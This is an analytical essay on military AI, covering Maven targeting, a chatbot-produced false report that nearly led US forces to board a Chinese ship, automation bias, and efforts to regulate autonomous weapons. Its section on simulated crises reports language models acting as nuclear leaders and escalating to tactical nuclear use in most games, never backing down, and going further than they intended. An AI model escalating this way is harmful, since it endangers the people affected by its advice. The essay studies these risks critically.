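In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study of Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven in December 2017. The United States had already been carrying out raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mainly against the armed group Al Shabaab, so Shabibi could compare the periods before and after Maven arrived. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after its arrival, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Supporters of AI targeting argue that it should reduce such harm by making strikes more accurate.

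Developers trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The country was an unusually permissive setting for a trial. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

The study does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so Shabibi could compare two periods but not strikes with and without the software. Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. If a military doubles its strikes and each one kills as many civilians as before, deaths will double without any loss of accuracy. The early Maven was also mainly an image-recognition tool and lacked the language models that officers used in the Iran campaign.

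The finding still counts against the claim that AI had already made American strikes safer, because people who claim this should be able to point to places where harm decreased. If Maven helped the military strike more often, it could have increased deaths even while making each strike slightly more accurate.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor, Barakat, who lost his right arm, said they had finished work at an olive press and were driving home.

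The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. The public evidence does not show whether the commander did so because of the software's alert or because the vehicle was moving near the raid.

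## The false report about a Chinese ship and the risk of war by mistake

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was still at war with Iran, another unchecked claim sent US forces towards the wrong target, a ship from China, which has nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had used a chatbot to help produce a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but it circulated across the US military.

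### What CNN's sources said

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a summary for the shipping news site gCaptain, gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo.
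3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. US forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN had four anonymous sources, but not all of them vouched for every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage that shows which details came from which sources.

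| Claim | CNN's sources for it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship because of the report | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

The planned interception is therefore fairly well supported for a story based on anonymous sources, but the most quoted line comes from one person. Other outlets repeated CNN's report without independently confirming it.

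CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The model is hard to guess from the date because the incident could have happened before or after 1 May, when, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

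People outside the government don't know which model was used, so they can't tell whether anyone had tested it for reading manifests. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 did not require such a test. President Trump's memorandum does cover chatbots, but it dates from June, probably too late to have applied in this case.

It is also unclear what made officials look again. The safeguards worked, though late, if a compulsory review before any boarding caught the error, but the outcome depended on luck if one officer happened to find the claim odd. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered the error, but this looks like a misreading of CNN's sentence, which says that the analyst wrote the report and officials found the problem.

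The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no joint guidelines for catching them. A count of those earlier errors would be more useful than further detail about this one, because it would show whether this one was unusual.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Central Command did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's article, published two days after CNN's, quotes Chinese experts but no official. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned against putting speed ahead of verification. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, said that intelligence staff must keep checking information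 against several sources. The timing was awkward for both governments because China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington on 24 September.

### Automation bias or poor sourcing?

The analyst made a commission error by passing on a wrong answer from a machine. The evidence for automation bias is stronger here than in the Minab strike, because the analyst could probably have reached better evidence than the chatbot's answer. Officials found the mistake by examining the intelligence behind the report, and the analyst had asked the chatbot about some of that intelligence.

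The analyst's reasons are still unknown. The obvious explanation is that the analyst trusted the chatbot, but the analyst may have been in a hurry, or checked the manifest and misunderstood it. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, a chatbot might correctly answer that such pumps can be used to enrich uranium, and a careless analyst could report that possibility as a finding.

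The Maritime Executive instead writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", and Ars Technica, which Feng quotes, also calls the mistake a hallucination, meaning the model invented something. CNN's own wording, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, fits either version. The difference matters because testers can catch inventions by comparing each answer with its source documents, but to catch an overstated suspicion they need someone who knows what vacuum pumps are for.

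An error like the one in 2026 does not require AI. American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals.

AI may still have made the error easier to commit and harder to notice. A single analyst could turn a manifest into a finished report without asking a specialist in shipping or nuclear equipment, and the report looked like any other. The officers who received it may not have known that a machine had supplied the central claim, so they did not necessarily show automation bias. Their position was much like that of the senior Israeli commanders who could not tell whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm.

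The analyst probably trusted the chatbot too much, and the officers who planned the boarding did not ask early enough where the claim came from. Training would help the analyst, but for the officers, the report would have to state which claims came from a model and what evidence supported them.

The alarming claim also deserved more checking than most because it was so unlikely. If, to use invented figures, analysts run 5,000 manifests a year through a chatbot that wrongly reports nuclear components in one case in 1,000, they will get five false reports a year. If only one ship in 50,000 really carries such parts, they will see a true report about once a decade, compared with roughly 50 false ones. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is worse here because the subject is so serious that officers feel they have to act at once.

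### False alarms and Stanislav Petrov

A false alarm can start a crisis because people respond to a threat that does not exist. The report about the Chinese ship was a false alarm that officials stopped late. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of someone who stopped a false alarm early.

In September 1983 Petrov was on duty when Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. He had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction; the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine.

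Petrov's case shows that a sceptical operator who first receives a false warning can stop it. Once a warning has gone up the chain of command, each office that repeats it gives it more authority without adding evidence. In 2026, nobody stopped the claim about the ship before it went up the chain, and it reached people who could launch aircraft.

Petrov may have prevented a war, but this is less certain than the popular story suggests. He could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a nuclear attack based on a report of five missiles. They might have done so in such a tense year, but they might also have waited for radar to confirm it.

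The Petrov case also doesn't prove that operators should generally distrust their machines. If a warning system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and the chance of a real attack on any night is one in 100,000, about 99% of its alarms will be false. An officer who dismisses every alarm without looking at it will usually be right and will seem as wise as Petrov, but will also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

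Petrov compared the alarm with independent evidence. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 could hardly make such a comparison.

AI could make that comparison harder. Software that combines satellite and radar data into a single estimate might show an officer "87% likely" and hide that the radar screen is blank. The chatbot in the ship case also merged different kinds of intelligence into one answer. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and that the risk extends to ordinary sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command. The ship report came from one of those systems, though it concerned a boarding rather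 than a nuclear launch.

Horowitz adds that developers would have to train a missile-warning model largely on simulated attacks, since there is no large set of real ones. Its test results would depend on how well the simulations matched a real attack. After years without an attack, an officer could know how often the model raised false alarms, but not how often it would miss a launch.

### Unintended attacks

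People can also fire at something that nobody meant to attack, as the Patriot crews and the crew of the Vincennes did.

The boarding of the Chinese ship would have been deliberate, but it could easily have led to an attack that no commander had planned. The armed team would have boarded believing that the crew was smuggling nuclear components. If a sailor had run towards a locked hold, the team might have taken it as an attempt to destroy evidence. The crew of the Vincennes made a similar mistake when, expecting an attack, they took an airliner for a hostile aircraft.

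Killing Chinese sailors would have caused a grave crisis, though not necessarily a war. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Neither incident led to fighting between the two countries, nor did the one involving the Yinhe.

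Three cases are very little evidence. The formula testers use for trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, puts the chance that such an incident leads to war at no more than about 63%, with 95% confidence. Nobody thinks the chance is that high, but three cases are too few to support a tighter limit. The 2026 boarding would also have happened during a war, with many more armed ships and aircraft nearby. The Maritime Executive judged that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer claim than the source's "almost started a war".

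### Less time to check

An error is more dangerous when there is no time to find it. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and leaders need part of that time to receive the warning and get on the phone.

Horowitz describes how AI could reduce the time further, even if nobody connects it to nuclear weapons. If software speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear losing its forces or its leaders before it can decide what to do. It might then adopt a policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning, before the enemy's weapons land, or authorise local commanders in advance to use them. Either policy leaves fewer chances to discover a false alarm. Horowitz also cites Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the quick, intuitive judgements people tend to make under pressure and slower, deliberate ones.

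AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose detecting a launch takes five minutes of a 30-minute missile flight and confirming it takes another 10, which leaves 15 minutes for a decision. A model that detects the launch in two minutes would leave 18. Horowitz thinks such a gain could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. That would happen only if officials used the extra minutes to check the warning rather than to prepare a larger response.

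The ship incident is a poor example of a decision that had to be rushed. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots takes a day to cover 360 nautical miles, so it could not escape while someone reread a manifest. The ship might have been close to port, which would have left less time, but CNN did not report its destination.

Software also speeds up some steps more than others. A chatbot can turn intelligence about a manifest into a polished report in minutes, but verifying the cargo may still require tracing the shipper, finding an expert and asking another agency. If the military starts preparing as soon as a report arrives, faster writing leaves less time for verification unless commanders delay the operation until the checks are finished.

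### When a rival cannot tell an accident from an attack

A government that is attacked by mistake has to decide whether the attack was deliberate. China's government did not accept the American explanation that the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was a mistake. An error made with AI could be even harder to explain, because outsiders cannot see how much of a decision the software made. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to signal that something was an accident when software is involved.

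If American troops had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, Washington could have truthfully told Beijing that a chatbot had misread some intelligence. But a government that had boarded the ship to test China's reaction could have given the same excuse, so the explanation would have been weak evidence of a mistake.

The chatbot's records would have been more convincing to China, since they would have shown the question, the sources and the wrong answer. But the sources included intercepted signals, and the United States would have been reluctant to share the records because they could have revealed how it collects those signals.

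A rival must also interpret many ambiguous acts at once during a crisis. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* opens with a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which the author played an adviser to Xi. In the simulation, the United States announced a delivery of missiles to the island, China responded with large military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier then arrived to lead exercises with Australia and Japan. The author describes ships and aircraft crowding the region with unclear intentions. A mistaken boarding during such a crisis would look like another deliberate step in the escalation.

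A misread accident does not always make a conflict worse. Some historians think Iran's leaders took the shooting down of Flight 655 as a sign that the United States was about to join Iraq's war against them, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire later that month. But Iran was exhausted by then and had little prospect of winning. A stronger state that mistook an accident for a deliberate attack might decide it had to respond.

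### Pressure to use systems before they are ready

Competition between states can lead them to use badly tested systems. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, American officials say the country must not fall behind in adopting AI, in case it one day has to fight China or another adversary. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that more than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and that people inside and outside the Trump administration have replied, "What about China?" Those asking this question fear losing a lead they estimate at about six months.

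Industry adds to the pressure to buy quickly. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China through excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells the Maven system, so he has a commercial interest in faster purchases, though he may be right about the bureaucracy.

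The concern about China has some basis. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that China's armed forces sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and found demand for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. The requests are only a sign of what the military wants, and some of these systems may never work. But American planners who read the requests have a reason to hurry, and so may Chinese planners, who can read Hegseth's strategy.

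A simple game shows why both countries might rush even if neither wants to. Each country gets 3 points if both test thoroughly and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country then does better by rushing, whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1), so both rush and get 2 points each instead of 3.

The result depends on the assumption that an untested system is an advantage to the country that uses it. If we subtract 2 points from any country that rushes, to account for accidents and false reports among its own forces, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 3 instead of 2 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The ship incident was a small example of such harm. A false report led the United States to send up aircraft and prepare a boarding team in the middle of a war. A government that recognizes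 this harm has a selfish reason to test, even without an agreement with its rival.

The six-month lead apparently measures how good the two countries' models are, so it does not settle how long the testing should take. A military with a better model can still fall behind if its staff don't know when to believe it. If the lead instead measured how soon each military could use a new model, a 30-day test would use up about a sixth of it.

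Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported in May that some American officers had warned against adopting AI too hastily. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation and arms races, even as China pursues similar capabilities.

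### Simulated crises

No real crisis has yet shown how leaders behave when they take advice from language models, so researchers have simulated crises instead. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

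At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for battlefield use, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. In 86% of the games, at least one action went further than the model had intended. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply as deadlines approached.

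An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), found much less nuclear use. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The study tested five models in three starting situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms, but they rarely used nuclear weapons.

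The difference probably comes more from the games than from the models. Payne's players began in a nuclear crisis and chose from a ladder of actions that included nuclear use, while one of Rivera's situations began with no conflict. So neither percentage is an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Companies have also replaced all of these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

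*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Their choices broadly agreed, but the simulated teams could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. The broad agreement is only partly reassuring, because the experts were not facing real consequences either.

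All three studies used models as decision-makers or advisers, whereas the chatbot in the ship incident got a fact wrong. The two problems could combine, though none of the studies tested this. An officer who believes a false report about a ship's cargo might ask a model what to do, and the model would reason from the same false report. If it also leaned towards forceful options, its advice would give the officer no reason to check the manifest. A useful experiment would give human teams a false intelligence report, vary whether it was labelled as AI-generated, and count how many teams asked for the source before acting.

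### Secure nuclear forces as the main safeguard

Horowitz, who worked on military technology policy at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubts that AI will necessarily make nuclear war more likely. He thinks the danger depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy attack and allow them to retaliate. A state with submarines that nobody can find has little reason to launch in haste or to hand part of the decision to unreliable software, but one that fears losing all its nuclear weapons in a first strike may accept more risk to act faster. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted to take that risk than the United States.

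AI could weaken such forces by making them easier to find. Drones might track the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines. Horowitz is sceptical, because an attacker would have to find all the trucks at the same time and hit them before they moved, and watching the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors and better batteries.

The arithmetic partly supports Horowitz. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 missile trucks, and the chances are independent, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99% for each truck, the chance rises to 67%. A fairly small improvement in tracking could therefore cause confidence in a second-strike force to collapse. Horowitz acknowledges that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

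His argument is reassuring about the risk of nuclear war over the Chinese ship, but it applies much less to the boarding itself. The seizure of a cargo ship by American troops would not have given China reason to fear for its nuclear forces, so it would have had time to protest, investigate and negotiate. But secure nuclear forces did not stop the false report from reaching commanders. They may even make smaller confrontations more likely, if leaders feel safe enough to risk them. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox.

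Horowitz also argues that militaries want weapons that work, test their systems strictly, and do not want to give up control over nuclear weapons. This argument is convincing for nuclear launch, where the United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop. It is less convincing for an analyst's chatbot, which may not have gone through comparable testing. In the ship incident, a human was also in the loop at every stage until the aircraft took off.

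His article gives another reason for optimism, which is that over-trust may fall as people gain experience. He describes three periods in the life of a new technology. At first, people expect more from the technology than it can do, and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which people distrust a system that has become better than they think. Eventually their expectations match its performance. His example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better rifles that were already available.

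Horowitz calls the model notional, and the evidence for it is mixed. The experiment he ran with Kahn suggested that people who know a lot about AI rely on it less than people who know a little, but it included too few experts to establish this. Patriot had been in service for about two decades when its crews shot down two friendly aircraft, so time alone did not make their trust match its accuracy. The crews had practised with the system a lot but had little training in how it failed.

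Experience with reliable automation can also lead people to watch it less closely. What analysts learn about a model's weaknesses becomes much less useful when a new model replaces the old one, so a department that aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their release may spend a long time in the first of Horowitz's periods.

The ship incident could instead make the military distrust AI too much. Horowitz warns that early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology, although he also thinks a little excess doubt may be useful when detecting a missile attack. An officer who remembers the false report may hesitate over the next one that names a ship with nuclear cargo. That hesitation will usually be right, but if the next report is true and the officer dismisses it because a chatbot helped write it, the weapons parts will reach their destination.

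## Rules, training and testing standards meant to reduce the risk

Officers who can check a model's output are less likely to act on a false report or dismiss a true one. Training and better screens can help them directly. Purchasing rules and agreements between governments could also help, but there is much less evidence that they work.

### Training people to check

Each military trains its own operators, so it can improve their training without a new law or treaty. The main aim is to reduce over-trust in AI, but poorly designed training can make operators reject good advice.

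In their brief for CSET, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for what users must understand about a system. They give the example of Tesla, which had no such standards. In December 2023, after regulators had examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent and eventually suspended drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. Tesla required no training, and drivers could ignore a written summary. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and in November 2024 it was still unclear whether the changes had worked.

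A military can make training compulsory, but a lecture on automation bias will probably achieve little by itself. Teaching the students in Skitka's study about the two types of error reduced only one of them, and medical students who were told to double-check their software still missed most of its errors. The West Point cadets did better than the public, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason.

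Practice at spotting wrong answers looks more promising. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who learned the correct answer after each question were much better at resisting a model that had already been wrong four times. Instructors could mix known errors into an exercise and tell analysts immediately afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar with baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. An army would have to limit planted targets to exercises, because in a live operation someone might attack one.

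Analysts would also need to repeat the training whenever the model changed. The CSET brief cites a study in which drivers who first used a capable automated system later trusted other systems that may have been less capable. Analysts could likewise carry over their trust when a supplier replaces a model. Before each retraining, instructors would have to test the new model to find out where it goes wrong. The analysts' time is a smaller obstacle, since a four-hour refresher every month would take only 2.5% of a 160-hour working month.

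### Designing screens that make people check

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Greater effort to verify the advice made people less complacent about wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that encourage users to think critically and check the advice themselves.

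This seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that printing "Verify" beside an instruction had no effect. The likely difference is that her students could ignore the word and carry on. A stronger design would make the check a condition of going further. For the launcher detector, it might work like this:

1. The software draws a box around the truck but hides its label.
2. The analyst records what she thinks the object is.
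3. The software shows its label beside the latest photograph of the same vehicle.
4. If she and the software disagree, a second analyst examines the evidence without seeing either answer.

The photograph of the irrigation pipe would then have appeared without extra clicks. The analyst could still have glanced at it and missed the pipe, as the students inspecting circuit boards missed defects they had looked at. Romeo and Conti's evidence also comes from civilian settings, so a military would need to test such a design on its own analysts and count the errors they catch.

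If the extra steps add two minutes for each object and an analyst handles 150 objects in a shift, they will take five hours, and a busy commander will switch them off. The unit could instead require them only for the 30 objects that the software labels as possible targets and for a random tenth of the other 120. That makes 42 checks, or 84 minutes. But a real launcher that the software has labelled as a farm truck would probably not get the full check, so this version does more to prevent commission errors than omission errors.

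A screen should also show which equipment has failed and how old the information is. Sailors on the USS Gettysburg needed a warning about failed equipment. Commanders planning strikes on Iran reportedly bypassed a warning about old information, so militaries should also set rules for who may override a warning. A commander could require a second officer to sign for each override, which would add a few minutes and leave a record.

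The CSET brief adds that designers should keep an interface consistent through upgrades and explain any change to existing users. If amber meant "old data" in one version of a targeting program and "low confidence" in the next, an experienced analyst would be more likely than a new one to misread it.

### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards contracts for them. Each system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. If enacted, the requirement would bind the Pentagon and its suppliers. It mainly addresses weak testing, but it could also reduce over-trust by making users aware of where a system fails.

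The supplier would have to deliver a "model card" recording what the developers trained the system on, where they tested it, how it failed and what it should not be used for. An analyst could learn more from these details than from a general claim that the system was "extensively tested". For example, a card for the launcher detector might read: "Tested on daytime images of desert roads. Missed 5% of launchers. Not tested on snow. Do not use at night."

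ARI argues that opacity, brittleness and vulnerability to deliberate tricks are "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Its example is Maven, whose image-recognition software had been trained mostly on footage of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When US staff tried to follow refugee movements in Ukraine with it, the software was not much use until developers added satellite images of that country. Better staff training could not have made up for the missing images.

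The example also counts slightly against ARI's claim that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, because the staff noticed the problem and the developers then corrected it. That was possible because the failure was obvious and the task was fairly safe. When a detector mislabels a few trucks with high confidence, the error is harder to catch and does more harm.

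Operators can't repair a design fault, but they can often work around one they know about. A Patriot crew could not narrow the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, but commanders who knew how broad those criteria were could still have told crews to wait for a second source when no missile threat was expected. The argument for certification therefore holds even when operators can work around a fault, because they need to know about it first, and a model card would describe it.

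Purchasing is a sensible stage at which to intervene. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a briefing on a SIPRI report that describes purchasing as the stage at which militaries specify how people and machines will work together. Some tests may have to wait until after a contract is awarded, because a supplier without one may have no access to classified images or military analysts and could test only the software. The government could require basic tests before it awards the contract and a trial with real analysts before anyone uses the system in operations.

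Romeo and Conti's findings suggest that a supplier could meet the explainability standard with a feature that increases users' trust without improving their accuracy. A better standard would measure how many of the system's wrong answers users catch with and without the explanation.

One objection to certification is that it slows the military's adoption of AI, which Defense Secretary Hegseth wants to happen at "wartime speed". The objection is strongest for models that change often. If a supplier releases a new model every 60 days and certification takes 45, the newest certified model will always be between 45 and 105 days old, which exceeds the Pentagon's 30-day target.

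ARI responds that putting off safeguards makes them harder to impose, because units come to depend on the systems they have and programmes gain supporters. The department could also avoid much of the delay from certification by building one large set of representative cases, running each new version of a model through it, and repeating the full certification only when the results get worse or somebody wants to use the model for a new task. A model that drafts supply requests could go through a much lighter version of this process than one that ranks targets.

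ARI also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. The figure comes partly from laboratory research on drivers of automated cars. ARI concludes that people understand very little of a situation in under about three seconds and that their understanding improves until about seven. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

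The five-second minimum would have changed little in the cases that worry people most. The exemption would probably cover Patriot, although ARI relies heavily on the 2003 shootdowns as evidence. ARI also writes that operators could not meaningfully override Patriot in less than 10 seconds, which suggests five is too short. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, and the officers using it already spent about 20 seconds on each name, four times the minimum. ARI accepts that time alone does not guarantee proper oversight.

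### International promises

Three international efforts deal with human control of military AI. They cover different systems, and none of them was legally binding in late 2026.

| | 2023 Political Declaration | UN draft on autonomous weapons | 2024 US–China statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Yes | Probably | No |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot that drafts intelligence reports | Yes | No | No |
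| AI that helps to detect a nuclear attack | Yes | No | No |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | Not specifically | No | Yes |

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. According to Kahn and colleagues' West Point paper, it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand what it can and can't do, and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". It also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. It applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons.

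Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024, but China and Russia had not. It has no inspectors or penalties, and there is little evidence that it changes what governments do. The United States, which launched it, has since shrunk the Pentagon's independent testing office. The declaration may still help officials get money for training, because they can point to their government's promise.

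Support for a related series of summits has weakened. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the next agreement, which was meant to turn the earlier ideas into practical steps.

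### The UN weapons talks

The UN talks could eventually produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The May 2025 draft of the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) told states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. By December, the wording had changed to "prevent and mitigate". This was stronger in one way, because states could no longer choose only one measure. But it dropped "detect", which was the most useful part for testers. A state could claim to have mitigated automation bias by giving its operators a lecture, but to detect it, the state would have to measure how often operators accepted wrong answers.

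The December draft also called for operator training and for realistic simulations during testing. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve similar provisions in the July draft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) emphasized testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and the requirement that a weapon identify and select targets predictably and reliably.

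Much of this was dropped in the last week of talks. An automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair introducing a revised text on 3 September. He had changed one paragraph because understanding "is difficult to ensure", and the new version asked only that something "can be understood". This is a real concession, because a manual could meet the new wording even if nobody had read it.

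The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. The final version omits the draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons, but keeps a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Two days before the report was adopted, Armenia had welcomed the draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias". Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on automation bias among the cuts.

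In November, the convention's review conference considered whether to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, states were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

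Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while Løvold, who supports a treaty, thinks that states serious about one must now pursue it elsewhere. Løvold's pessimism seems better founded, because the United States and Russia keep their veto and neither has shown any sign of wanting binding rules.

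The existing laws of war give a programme manager little guidance on how many trials to run or how to supervise software, and a treaty could supply some. The objections to a treaty still have some merit. Russia argues that the existing laws already govern autonomous weapons, and those laws do forbid indiscriminate attacks whatever tool an army uses. A duty to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" would also be hard to enforce, because every state could say it had tried.

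Even a strong treaty would leave a large gap, because the talks concern only autonomous weapons. The clause on automation bias would help the people who activate and supervise those weapons. It would not apply to Lavender, Maven or a chatbot that misreads a ship's manifest, because a person makes the final decision when using them, though automation bias is at least as much of a problem there.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

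In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement aims only to prevent software from starting a nuclear war by itself. It is a political promise by two leaders, and Biden has since left office. It gives neither country a way to check that the other is keeping it.

It is hard to say whether the promise by the United States and China to keep launch decisions under human control changed anything, because neither government was known to want software to make those decisions. The promise may still be useful, because an American official who proposed automating a launch would have to explain why the country should break it. Chinese planners also have slightly less reason to fear that the United States has already automated the decision.

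The statement promises human control of the decision but does not cover the advice given to the person making it. A president with six minutes to decide might receive a single AI estimate that does not show that the radar screen is blank, and approve retaliation because another program ranked it first. This would keep the promise because a human controlled the decision, even though software supplied almost everything the president knew.

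The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. That puts a person at the warning screen, where Petrov sat, but that person might still believe a false warning.

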